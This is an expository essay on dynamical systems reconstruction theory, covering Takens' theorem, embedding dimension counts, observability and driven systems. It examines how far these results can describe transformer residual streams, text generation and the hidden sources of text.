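# What dynamical systems reconstruction theory can and cannot say about transformer internals

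## What is dynamical systems reconstruction, and where could it apply in a transformer?

Dynamical systems reconstruction is a set of mathematical results and techniques for inferring the hidden state of a changing system from a record of partial measurements, such as the temperature at one weather station or the voltage at one electrode in a brain. Several theorems give conditions under which a stretch of such a record can stand in for the full list of the system's variables. According to *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007), an online notebook entry, Packard, Crutchfield, Farmer and Shaw first published the idea in 1980, and the mathematician Floris Takens then gave the first proof that it can work.

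Several researchers have since applied this mathematics to the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A language model responds as though it had worked out things that its input text leaves unstated, such as who is speaking or where an argument is heading. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) suggested that reconstruction theory might explain this ability, because a history of a few observed variables can provably reveal unobserved ones. Whether the proof applies depends on which part of a transformer, or of the world outside it, corresponds to each quantity in the theorems.

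### A pendulum and one camera

Take a frictionless pendulum, a weight on a light rod one metre long. Two numbers fix its entire future: the angle $\theta$ from the vertical and the angular velocity $\omega$. Together they make up its *state*, meaning everything about a system now that its future depends on. All possible states form the *state space*, which for the pendulum is a surface with angle along one axis and velocity along the other. An *update rule* takes each state to the next. For the pendulum the rule is a pair of equations, which *Bilevel optimization for data-driven learning of Koopman embeddings using kernel-based autoencoders* (2026) uses as a test case:

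$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\ell$ the length of the rod. From any starting state the rule traces a path through the state space, a *trajectory*. Two trajectories can never cross, as Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out, because the rule would then give two different directions at one point. The pendulum is also an *autonomous system*: its update rule is the same at every step and takes no outside input. A child pushing it at odd moments would end that.

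Suppose a camera records only the angle. The rule that turns a state into a measurement is the *observation function*, and this one keeps $\theta$ and drops $\omega$. Real instruments usually lose more information. A lecturer on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's online course site, describes an angle sensor on a driven pendulum that was precise only to 0.7 degrees and reset to zero after a full turn, so 361 degrees looked the same as 1 degree.

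One reading leaves the direction of motion open. An angle of 0.10 radians, about six degrees, fits a pendulum on its way up and equally well one on its way down, and the two have different futures. Add the reading from a tenth of a second earlier. If that was 0.05, the pendulum is rising at roughly half a radian per second; if it was 0.15, the pendulum is falling at about the same speed. The earlier position does the work of the missing velocity. In fact, for a short interval $\tau$ between readings, the update rule has a good approximation in readings alone:

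$$\theta_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\theta_{\text{now}} - \theta_{\text{before}} - \frac{g}{\ell}\,\tau^2 \sin\theta_{\text{now}}.$$

It gives 0.14 as the next angle for the rising pendulum and 0.04 for the falling one, and velocity appears nowhere in it.

The pair $(\theta_{\text{now}}, \theta_{\text{before}})$ is a *delay vector*, which stacks the current measurement with earlier ones. With $k$ readings of a measured quantity $x$, the delay vector is $(x(t), x(t-\tau), \ldots, x(t-(k-1)\tau))$. *Delay Embedding of Periodic Orbits Using a Fixed Observation Function* (2017) recounts that early work on the method already treated delay vectors as equivalent to vectors of derivatives (position, velocity, acceleration and so on). The pendulum shows why, because the difference between two close readings of its angle, divided by the interval, is nearly the velocity. ThatsMaths' *Embedding* (2021)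 illustrates this with a film of a pendulum. The sine of the swing angle looks like a scatter of dots when plotted frame by frame, but it falls on a closed curve when plotted against its own value three frames later. The curve is much like the loop that the pendulum traces in the plane of angle and velocity.

The interval between readings matters. Shalizi (2009), in *Chaos, Complexity, and Inference*, warns against delays that are multiples of a system's period. A camera that fires once per full swing records the same angle every time, so the second reading adds nothing. A delay of half a swing also fails, because the pendulum is then at the mirror-image angle whichever way it was moving. For the one-metre pendulum, any gap under about one second is safe. Two readings are enough here because the pendulum is so simple. Takens' theorem and its successors address how many readings a system needs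 in general and which observation functions are good enough.

A pendulum with friction slows down and ends up hanging still, however it started. A clock pendulum, which the mechanism nudges on every swing, settles into one particular swing. The set of states that a system settles onto in the long run is its *attractor*. The attractor is a single point for the slowing pendulum and a closed loop for the clock pendulum. The frictionless pendulum has no attractor of this kind, because it keeps whatever swing it has. Attractors matter to reconstruction because a system with many variables may settle onto a small set of states, and the delay vector then only has to distinguish the states in that set.

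Some attractors are much more intricate. The standard example is the attractor of the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a model of atmospheric convection. It looks like a pair of butterfly wings. Trajectories on it never repeat, and two that start very close together separate exponentially fast, which is the defining feature of *chaos*. One of the system's three variables looks irregular when plotted over time, but the two wings reappear when ThatsMaths plots that variable against its own value six steps later.

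### Two words with two meanings each

*Reconstruction* has an older and a newer use, with different standards of success. In the older use, the aim is to recover a state space from measurements. This succeeds when each delay vector corresponds to exactly one state and nearby vectors correspond to nearby states. Shalizi stresses that the procedure requires no knowledge of the equations or even of what the state variables are. However, it recovers the state only up to a smooth change of coordinates. In the camera example, a pair of angles takes the place of angle and velocity, but the velocity itself is never recovered. Shalizi adds that the method needs "very complete determinism", a condition that is difficult to meet with language.

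The newer use, common in machine learning, refers to training a model to reproduce a system's long-run behaviour. Durstewitz and colleagues call such a model a surrogate and require it to settle onto the same attractor as the original, with the same geometry and the same statistics over time. Good short-term forecasts are not enough, as *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) also argues. A network might predict the pendulum's next angle very accurately, which it could hardly do without some stand-in for the velocity, but add a little energy at every step when run on its own predictions, until the simulated pendulum swings over the top. That network would have recovered the state but failed as a surrogate. Durstewitz and colleagues know of no transformer-based model that passes the surrogate test by their measures. This does not settle whether transformers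 recover hidden states, which is the subject of most claims about transformer internals.

*Embedding* causes more confusion, because both fields use the word constantly but in different senses. In mathematics, an embedding is a one-to-one map that preserves the shape of a set up to smooth or continuous deformation. The map from the pendulum's loop of states to pairs of readings is an embedding, because it may stretch or tilt the loop but the result is still a loop. The map from states to single readings is not an embedding, because it flattens the loop onto a line and sends rising and falling states to the same point. In machine learning, an embedding is usually the list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or other item of input. The two senses have little in common, since a vocabulary is a finite list of separate items, with no shape for a map to preserve. *A Mechanistic Analysis of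 Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) uses both within a few pages, in the phrases "learned input embedding" and "delay-coordinate embeddings". The list of numbers can be called a *token vector*, which leaves "embedding" free for the mathematical sense.

### What a decoder-only transformer computes

A *decoder-only transformer*, the type behind most chatbots, takes text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into them. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up the token vector, a row in a table learned in training.

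Every position in the text then has a running vector of its own, the *residual stream*. It starts as the token vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out some rescaling steps for simplicity, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

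where $h$ stands for the streams at all positions together. The stream at any depth is therefore the token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, examined, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 entries.

The attention step (Attn) is the only one that moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every position up to and including its own. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into *attention weights*, which are never negative and add up to one. The model uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", then transforms the average and adds the result to the stream. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The attention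 weights vary with the text, whereas the delays in a classical delay vector are fixed. The other step, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the latest position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary item (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A separate rule then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In the simple scheme described in *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), the oldest entry drops out of the window as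 each new one arrives.

### Three candidates for "the system"

A reconstruction theorem applies only once we specify which system has the state and what counts as time. Work on transformers contains three candidates, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

One place to apply reconstruction is the set of activations across layers, holding the text fixed and treating depth as time. Each layer takes the current residual stream and adds a small change to it, much as a program that simulates a pendulum updates its state at each time step. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) traces the trajectory view of transformers to this parallel. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that transformers lack the inherent dynamics in time that recurrent networks have. Every layer also has its own weights, so the update rule changes at each step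 and the system is not autonomous, as Jaca and colleagues note. And because attention brings in vectors from other positions, the stream's next value at one position depends on more than its current value there, so the stream at a single position is not strictly a state.

Text generation is another candidate. The state is the contents of the context window, the update rule is the model together with the rule for picking tokens, and each new token is one time step. Jaca and colleagues write this as $H_{t+1} = F(H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the stack of hidden vectors in the window, and follow the newest token's vector at one fixed layer from step to step. They call this path "horizontal" and the path across layers "vertical". Their equation describes a deterministic system, which is correct when the software always picks the most probable token. If the software samples tokens at random, the same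 window can have many different continuations, so the window alone doesn't determine the next one.

The system to reconstruct could also be the unseen source that produced the data. Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on noisy readings of a single Lorenz variable, so the source was the full three-variable system. Duthé and colleagues give the example of an oscillator whose position is visible but whose velocity is not, as with the filmed pendulum. The transformer is then more like the person studying the film than the system under study. For a language model, the source would be whatever lies behind the text: writers, what they know and intend, and the events they describe. It is far from obvious that these together have a state in the sense that a pendulum does, let alone a smooth and deterministic update rule.

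Of the three candidates, only the unseen source fits the problem that reconstruction theory was made for, where the state is hidden and only a lossy record of it is available. Across layers, a researcher with access to the model can read every activation directly, so there is nothing to reconstruct unless they choose to look at only a few coordinates. A finding about one candidate is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a tidy curve in the residual stream across layers would not show that the model had recovered the state of anything outside itself.

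Fernando and Guitchounts propose treating the residual stream as a trajectory through activation space, with one step per layer. Ostrow and colleagues propose that attention can act as a delay embedding, combining present and past inputs into a vector that determines the hidden state of the system producing those inputs.

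## What do the embedding and observability theorems guarantee?

Takens proved his theorem to answer a question about turbulence. When a fluid fills the gap between two cylinders and the inner one spins fast enough, an orderly flow becomes chaotic. The physicists Landau and Lifshitz attributed turbulence to more and more simultaneous, independent oscillations. Takens and David Ruelle had instead proposed a *strange attractor*, on which motion is usually chaotic and whose dimension is often not a whole number. Experimenters had recorded one component of the fluid's velocity at one point in the gap, and in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (1981), Takens set out to tell the two explanations apart from that record alone. He first had to prove that measurements of a single quantity over time contain enough information to do so.

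### Takens' theorem

The theorem concerns a system whose states form a *compact manifold* $M$ of dimension $d$. A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space from close up, as the surface of a ball looks flat to someone standing on it. Compact means, roughly, that the set is bounded and has no missing edges. The update rule $\phi$ must be a *diffeomorphism*, which is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The observation function $h$ assigns one real number to each state, also smoothly. Now start from a state $s$ and stack $2d+1$ successive readings:

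$$\Phi(s) = \big(h(s),\; h(\phi(s)),\; h(\phi^2(s)),\; \ldots,\; h(\phi^{2d}(s))\big).$$

For generic pairs $(\phi, h)$, the map $\Phi$ is an embedding of $M$ in $(2d+1)$-dimensional space, so no two states produce the same list of readings, and every small change in the state changes the list to first order. The list runs forwards from $s$, whereas a delay vector runs backwards from the present. The result holds for delay vectors too, because $\phi$ is invertible and the last state in the sequence therefore determines the first.

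*Generic* has a precise meaning here, namely that the good pairs form an open and dense set. A good pair stays good under any small enough change, and an arbitrarily small change can turn a bad pair into a good one. Neither fact shows that a particular pair is good. Takens' statement also treats the system itself as generic, which is awkward for anyone who has one specific system to study. Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues (2024), in *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding*, give a version for a fixed system in continuous time, where only the observation function has to be generic. The system must then meet two conditions:

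- At every equilibrium, the linearised update has eigenvalues that differ from one another and from 1. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which small displacements grow or shrink in one step along special directions.)
- No trajectory repeats itself with a period of $\tau, 2\tau, \ldots, k\tau$, where $\tau$ is the gap between readings and $k$ is the number of readings.

Robinson (2005) credits Aeyels with the first positive answer to the question, published in a control-theory journal in the same year as Takens' theorem. Takens' version became better known because it specifies how many equally spaced readings are enough.

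That number is sufficient, but fewer readings are often enough. The frictionless pendulum has two state variables, so the theorem guarantees success with five readings of the angle, yet two were enough in the camera example. The angle is an unusually convenient quantity to measure, while the theorem covers almost every smooth function of the state, including very inconvenient ones.

### Why twice the dimension plus one

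The number $2d+1$ is older than the theorem. Hassler Whitney proved in 1936 that an open and dense set of maps into $2d+1$ dimensions embed a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, as Sauer (2006), in *Attractor Reconstruction I*, recounts. The reason is a count of dimensions. Two curves on a sheet of paper typically cross at isolated points, and nudging one of them moves the crossing without removing it. Two curves in a room typically miss each other, and if they do touch, a nudge separates them. In general, two $d$-dimensional sheets in $k$-dimensional space overlap in a set of dimension

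$$d + d - k.$$

A map from a $d$-dimensional state space to $k$ readings fails to be one-to-one when two separate patches of states land on the same point. The images of two patches generically intersect in a set of dimension $2d - k$. For $k = 2d$ this is zero, so the images can cross at isolated points. For $k = 2d+1$ it is negative, so they don't meet. A loop of states, where $d = 1$, therefore needs three readings to ensure that a generic map is one-to-one. With two readings, its image may be a simple loop, but it may also be a figure eight, and no small adjustment will remove the crossing.

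Sauer gives a version of the argument that also works for sets with fractional dimension. Suppose that it takes about $\varepsilon^{-D}$ boxes of side $\varepsilon$ to cover a set, where $D$ is the set's *box-counting dimension*. There are then about $\varepsilon^{-2D}$ pairs of boxes. Under a randomly perturbed map into $k$ dimensions, the images of two boxes collide with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^k$, because they have to agree in all $k$ coordinates to within about $\varepsilon$. The chance of any collision is at most about

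$$\varepsilon^{-2D} \times \varepsilon^{k} = \varepsilon^{k-2D},$$

which shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$ when $k > 2D$.

Two sets on a line show how sharp this threshold can be. The middle-third Cantor set is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Its dimension is $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$, and twice that exceeds 1, the dimension of the line. If you slide a copy of the set along the line by any distance up to the length of the starting interval, the copy still shares at least one point with the original. Removing the middle three-fifths at each stage instead leaves a set of dimension $\log 2/\log 5 \approx 0.43$. Twice that is below 1, and for almost every shift the copy and the original share no points.

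Whitney's count assumes $2d+1$ independent measurements, while a delay vector repeats a single measurement. Most of Takens' proof goes into showing that the repeats are as good as independent measurements, which can fail on periodic orbits. If the system travels around a loop of states in exactly time $\tau$, all the readings in a delay vector are equal, so the loop collapses onto a line segment. A loop with period $2\tau$ also fails, though less obviously. Suppose $\delta(s)$ is the present reading minus the previous one. Half a period later the two readings have swapped places, so $\delta$ has changed sign, and because it varies continuously it must be zero somewhere on the loop. At that state and the state half a period away, every reading is the same number, so the two states share a delay vector no matter how many delays are added. A camera that fires once or twice per swing is a special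 case of this problem.

### Fractal attractors, filtered readings and fewer delays

Chaotic attractors are usually not manifolds, so Takens' theorem does not cover them directly. It can be applied to a smooth manifold that contains the attractor, but this requires more readings than necessary. In 1991 Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli proved a version for any compact set, with the box-counting dimension $D$ in place of $d$ and the requirement $k > 2D$. The Lorenz system has three state variables, so applying Takens' theorem to the whole state space requires seven readings. Its attractor has a box-counting dimension slightly above 2, so five are enough. Plotting a Lorenz variable against a single delayed copy of itself produces the familiar butterfly, but this picture is not an embedding because some sheets of the attractor lie on top of others.

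Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli also strengthened "generic" to *almost every* observation function. This is stronger because an open and dense set can have very small probability. For example, if the $n$th fraction in a list of all fractions between 0 and 1 is surrounded by an interval of length $0.01/2^n$, the intervals together form an open and dense set, but their total length is at most 0.01. In the version of the theorem quoted in *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2018), a polynomial in the state variables, of degree up to $2k$ and with randomly chosen coefficients, is added to any reasonably regular $h$. With probability one, the delay map of the resulting function is one-to-one on the whole set. The theorem requires that, for each $p$ below $k$, the states that repeat after $p$ steps form a set of dimension less than $p/2$, which is a milder condition than having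 no short periodic orbits at all.

A further result covers *filtered* delay vectors, whose entries are weighted sums of readings, such as moving averages. If $y$ is a vector of $w$ consecutive readings and $B$ is a constant matrix of weights, the filtered vector is $z = By$. Almost every observation function again gives a one-to-one map if more than $2D$ of the weighted sums are linearly independent. Periodic orbits need extra conditions, because a moving average over exactly one period has the same value at every point on the orbit and so cannot tell those points apart. The theorem does not cover weights that depend on the readings.

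The readings need not come at regular intervals. Sauer describes a device that adds up a positive signal from the system, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and starts again from zero. For typical signals, more than $2D$ successive gaps between firings determine the state, provided the system has finitely many equilibria.

All of these theorems guarantee that *every* state has its own delay vector. Barański and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that needs about half as many readings. They fix a probability distribution over the states, which represents how likely an experimenter is to encounter each one, and let the delay map fail on a set of probability zero. Then $k > D$ is enough for any distribution. Dimension counting suggests why, since with $k$ readings the overlaps have dimension about $2D - k$, which is less than $D$ when $k > D$, so they occupy a negligible part of the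 set. For the Lorenz attractor this means three readings. Their result also holds with the Hausdorff dimension, which is never larger than the box-counting dimension and is sometimes far smaller. Some compact sets have Hausdorff dimension zero but the same box-counting dimension as the space around them.

The weaker guarantee matters more for prediction, where rare failures are usually tolerable. Schroer, Sauer and colleagues (1998) had already studied forecasting from reconstructions that cross themselves. *Predicting dynamical systems with too few time-delay measurements* (2024) expresses the criterion in terms of probability. The delay map is almost surely one-to-one exactly when, for almost every delay vector, the distribution of states compatible with it is concentrated on a single state. Barański and colleagues left open whether experimenters working with systems of known dimension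 $D$ have found that about $D$ readings are enough in practice.

### Observability

Control engineers had been working on the same problem from another direction. A system is *observable* if different starting states always produce different output records. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman gave a complete test for linear systems. Let the state $s$ be a list of $n$ numbers, let the update be $s_{t+1} = A s_t$ for a matrix $A$, and let the reading be $C s_t$ for a row of weights $C$. The first $n$ readings are then a matrix times the starting state:

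$$\begin{pmatrix} y_0 \\ y_1 \\ \vdots \\ y_{n-1} \end{pmatrix} = \mathcal{O}\, s_0, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The system is observable if and only if $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, which means its rows are linearly independent and the equation has only one solution for $s_0$. Readings after the $n$th add nothing new, because $A^n$ is a linear combination of lower powers of $A$.

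For small swings, the pendulum is a linear system in $\theta$ and $\omega$. Write $\Omega = \sqrt{g/\ell}$, which is about 3.13 per second for a one-metre rod. Over a time $\tau$ the exact update is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\Omega\tau & \tfrac{1}{\Omega}\sin\Omega\tau \\ -\Omega\sin\Omega\tau & \cos\Omega\tau \end{pmatrix}.$$

The camera records the angle only, so $C = (1 \;\; 0)$ and

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \cos\Omega\tau & \tfrac{1}{\Omega}\sin\Omega\tau \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det\mathcal{O} = \frac{\sin\Omega\tau}{\Omega}.$$

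The determinant is zero, and the rank drops to one, exactly when $\tau$ is a whole number of half-swings, each lasting about 1.003 seconds. At any other interval, two readings determine both the angle and the velocity.

Some systems fail the test no matter which sensor is used. Suppose two tanks each lose the same fraction of their water every hour, and a gauge shows $c_1$ times the first volume plus $c_2$ times the second. Adding $c_2$ litres to the first tank and removing $c_1$ litres from the second leaves the gauge reading unchanged, both now and at every later hour. In this example, the matrix $A$ has a repeated eigenvalue. Sauer uses the same argument to show why the fractal version of Takens' theorem requires distinct eigenvalues at equilibria and periodic orbits.

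Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener extended the test to nonlinear systems in 1977. Their version replaces the rows $C, CA, CA^2$ and so on with the gradients of the reading $h$, its rate of change $\dot h$, the rate of change of that, and so on, each written as a function of the state. If these gradients span all $n$ dimensions at a state, the output distinguishes that state from its close neighbours. The full theorem also allows known inputs, such as a motor that an engineer controls. For the pendulum with a camera, $h = \theta$ and $\dot h = \omega$, whose gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the plane at every state, including those in large swings.

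The restriction to close neighbours is important. If we replace the camera with a sensor that records only the height of the weight, which depends on $\cos\theta$, the rank condition holds everywhere except at the two equilibria, hanging straight down and balancing upright. The sensor can therefore distinguish any other state from its close neighbours. But a pendulum at angle $\theta$ with velocity $\omega$ has exactly the same height record as its mirror image at $-\theta$ with velocity $-\omega$, so the sensor cannot distinguish these two states, which may be far apart.

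A system is observable if the map from starting states to output records is one-to-one. Takens' theorem guarantees this across the entire state space for generic pairs $(\phi, h)$, given a record of $2d+1$ readings. A linear system needs only $n$ readings because a linear map that separates neighbouring states separates all states. A nonlinear map can separate neighbouring states but still give distant states the same record, and for generic pairs the extra readings prevent this.

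What one gives up is the ability to check. Anyone who knows $A$ and $C$ can compute Kalman's rank, but there is no comparable calculation to confirm that a given nonlinear observation function is one of the generic ones. Bad choices do occur in practice, often because of symmetry. The Lorenz equations are

$$\dot x = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \dot y = \rho x - y - xz, \qquad \dot z = -\beta z + xy.$$

In the Lorenz system, changing the sign of both $x$ and $y$ leaves the evolution of $z$ unchanged. A record of $z$, however long, therefore cannot show which wing of the butterfly-shaped attractor the system is on, though a record of $x$ can. Topel and Ferguson (2026), in *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem*, warn of the same problem for molecules, where a measurement unaffected by mirror reflection cannot distinguish a left-handed arrangement of atoms from a right-handed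 one.

### What an embedding preserves

When $\Phi$ is an embedding, the delay vectors follow the update rule $\Phi \circ \phi \circ \Phi^{-1}$, which converts a vector back to a state, applies the original rule and converts the result to a vector again. This is the original system in different coordinates, so it has the same value for every property that a smooth change of coordinates preserves. The properties listed in *Stabilizing embedology* (Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues, 2018) are the number and types of fixed points and periodic orbits, the dimension of the attractor and the *Lyapunov exponents*, which are the average exponential rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. Takens was interested in another such property, *topological entropy*, which is roughly the rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with time, because it is zero for the Landau–Lifshitz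 oscillations and generally positive for a strange attractor.

An embedding preserves Lyapunov exponents even though it distorts distances. Suppose it stretches short distances by factors between $a$ and $b$, both positive. A separation $r(t)$ then becomes a separation between $a\,r(t)$ and $b\,r(t)$. The exponent is the long-run value of $\tfrac{1}{t}\log r(t)$, and the distortion shifts this by an amount between $\tfrac{1}{t}\log a$ and $\tfrac{1}{t}\log b$, both of which vanish as $t$ grows. This argument needs $\Phi$ to be an embedding in the full smooth sense, because a map that is only one-to-one could have $a = 0$.

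Delay vectors do not preserve the distances between states. Two states far apart may have nearly equal delay vectors, and two close states may have very different ones. This would be harmless with perfect readings, which Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues stress that the classical theorem assumes. With imperfect readings, small errors can grow. Recovering the pendulum's velocity from two angles means dividing by $\sin(\Omega\tau)/\Omega$, so an error of 0.01 radians in the second reading causes a velocity error of about 0.03 radians per second when the readings are half a second apart, and about 0.1 when they are a tenth of a second apart. At 0.99 seconds the error is 0.77, even though the rank condition holds at all three spacings.

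Eftekhari and colleagues studied when a delay map keeps distances roughly intact. They call $\Phi$ a *stable embedding* if, for all pairs of different states $s$ and $s'$ on the attractor,

$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; \frac{\lVert \Phi(s) - \Phi(s') \rVert^2}{k\,\lVert s - s' \rVert^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon_u,$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ and $\varepsilon_u$ are positive constants. The closer the constants are to each other, the more faithful the copy. Their main theorem draws the observation function at random from a large family and shows that the result is a stable embedding with high probability when a quantity called the *stable rank* is large enough. The stable rank measures how much the delayed readings jointly reveal about the attractor. It has to exceed a multiple of the attractor's dimension, and the multiple is larger for attractors that are big relative to how tightly they curve.

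How much extra delays help depends on how predictable the system is. For a fairly predictable system, the stable rank grows in proportion to the number of readings, so a number of delays proportional to the attractor's dimension is enough, much as in Takens' theorem. For a highly unpredictable system, the stable rank soon levels off, and even very long delay vectors may not give a stable embedding. Takens' theorem doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of system, because its condition $k > 2d$ is the same for both.

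The theorems also don't show how to recover the state from a delay vector. They guarantee that a smooth function does this, but the function could be extremely complicated. Topel and Ferguson train neural networks to approximate it. Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues also learn it from data, but they fit distributions of delay vectors to distributions of states instead of matching individual pairs. In their tests, this made the method more robust to sparse and noisy records.

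### Choosing the delays

With noise-free readings, almost any interval $\tau$ would work, so the theorems provide no basis for choosing one. With real readings, if $\tau$ is too short, successive readings are nearly equal and the delay vectors bunch up along a diagonal line, where a little noise hides the differences between them. If $\tau$ is too long and the system is chaotic, successive readings are almost unrelated. A common compromise is to choose the delay at the first minimum of the mutual information between the record and a delayed copy of itself, which measures how much one reading reveals about the other. Topel and Ferguson describe this rule and similar ones based on autocorrelation. They could reconstruct a simple predator–prey model with a wide range of delays. The protein villin, which moves on several time scales, was harder, and combining short and long delays in one vector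 improved the reconstruction.

The number of readings $k$ is usually a matter of trial. The dimension of the attractor is unknown at the start, so nobody can simply look up $2D$. The best-known procedure, *false nearest neighbours*, comes from Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel (1992) and works as follows:

1. Form all delay vectors of length $k$ and find the nearest neighbour of each.
2. Add one more reading to every vector.
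3. Count a neighbour as false if the extra reading pushes it much further away, for example to more than ten times the old distance.
4. Increase $k$ until almost no false neighbours remain.

A false neighbour is a state that looks close to another only because the vector is too short. A rising and a falling pendulum at the same angle have identical vectors when $k = 1$, but a second reading distinguishes them.

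The procedure can mislead because noise produces false neighbours at every length and the threshold in step 3 is a matter of judgement. Eftekhari and colleagues argue more broadly that most rules for choosing delays rest on empirical arguments and arbitrary criteria, and don't guarantee a good reconstruction.

### Driven and random systems

Everything so far has assumed an autonomous system. The mathematician Jaroslav Stark relaxed this assumption in 1999, in theorems that Sauer's lectures summarise. Suppose that a *driver* with state $u$ follows its own rule and pushes on a *response* system with state $s$, which does not push back:

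$$u_{t+1} = g(u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).$$

We observe only the response, through $h(s)$. Takens' theorem does not automatically apply even if we treat the driver and response as one large autonomous system. It covers generic update rules, and rules with strictly one-way influence are a special case that might all be exceptions to the theorem. Stark proved that if the driver has dimension $e$ and the response has dimension $d$, then $2d + 2e + 1$ readings of the response still generically reconstruct both. The condition on periodic orbits now applies to the driver, whose short periodic orbits must be isolated and have distinct eigenvalues.

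A second theorem needs only $2d+1$ readings but guarantees less. For a typical driver state, the delay map embeds the set of all response states that could accompany that driver state. Someone who already knows the driver's state can then work out the response's state from the readings.

Stark, Broomhead, Davies and Huke (2003) extended this second kind of theorem to random forcing, where a fresh random input arrives at every step. For almost every sequence of inputs, $2d+1$ readings embed the set of response states. But the delay map is different for each sequence, so recovering the state from the readings requires knowing the inputs. When the child pushes the pendulum at odd moments, two readings of the angle give the average velocity between them, but a shove of unknown size halfway through the interval leaves the present velocity unknown. We could correct for this if we had a record of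 every shove. Otherwise, the same two readings are consistent with many states.

Later summaries differ on how far this result reaches. Topel and Ferguson write that Takens' theorem holds under both deterministic and stochastic forcing, which is true only in this conditional sense. According to Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues, the number of readings needed increases with the dimension of the random input, and the theorem no longer holds for general random systems. Sauer's statement requires $2d+1$ readings regardless of the input's dimension, but it takes the input sequence as given. Both accounts would be correct if Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues mean reconstructing the inputs as well, since an endless sequence of independent inputs has infinitely many dimensions. For this reason, the notebook *State-Space Reconstruction* expresses regret that noise is treated as a driver. No theorem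 in this family recovers the state of a randomly forced system from its outputs alone.

### The assumptions

Applying these theorems to a transformer, or to the source of its data, would require the following:

1. **A state with a fixed update rule.** The same rule applies at every step and there is no outside input, unless the input comes from a driver with finitely many dimensions or is itself known.
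2. **Determinism.** The present state fixes the next one. Random inputs are acceptable only to someone who knows what they were.
3. **An invertible, regular update.** Different states never merge, and nearby states have nearby successors. Takens requires a smooth update with a smooth inverse, while the version for fractal sets that Barański and colleagues quote allows a somewhat rougher one.
4. **A compact set of states with finite dimension.** The surrounding space may be much larger than the set.
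5. **A continuous-valued observation of the current state.** The reading is a smooth, or at least Lipschitz, function of the state, which a choice from a finite vocabulary is not.
6. **A generic observation function.** In particular, it must not share a symmetry with the system that makes different states look alike forever.
7. **Enough readings.** More than $2D$ readings separate all states, and more than $D$ separate almost all of them. The delays are fixed, and so are the weights in any filter.
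8. **Few short periodic orbits.** Orbits whose period matches the delay, or a small multiple of it, can defeat any number of readings.
9. **Readings without noise.** With noisy readings, how much the delay map distorts distances matters as much as whether it is one-to-one.
10. **A long enough record.** The theorems concern the delay map itself. Estimating an attractor or an inverse function from data also requires a record that visits all the relevant states.

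## Is the residual stream a trajectory across layers?

A standard transformer lacks most of the properties that give the words "trajectory", "velocity" and "attractor" their meaning in dynamical systems theory. Researchers use these words to describe the residual stream because a transformer's layers resemble the time steps of a simulation.

### A layer as a time step

Suppose that a state $h$ changes continuously, with a velocity $v$ that depends on the state and on the time:

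$$\frac{dh}{dt} = v(h, t).$$

A computer can't follow this equation at every instant. The simplest workaround, Euler's method, treats the velocity as constant for a short time $\Delta$ and then computes it afresh:

$$h(t+\Delta) \approx h(t) + \Delta\, v(h(t), t).$$

A transformer layer computes $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $f_\ell$ is everything layer $\ell$ adds. This is an Euler step with step size $\Delta = 1$ and the layer number as time. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to residual networks, an image recognition design in which each layer also adds its output to its input. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) describes an early application to transformers that treats the tokens as particles and the network as a numerical solver for their motion.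 The MLP moves each particle independently, and attention makes the particles interact.

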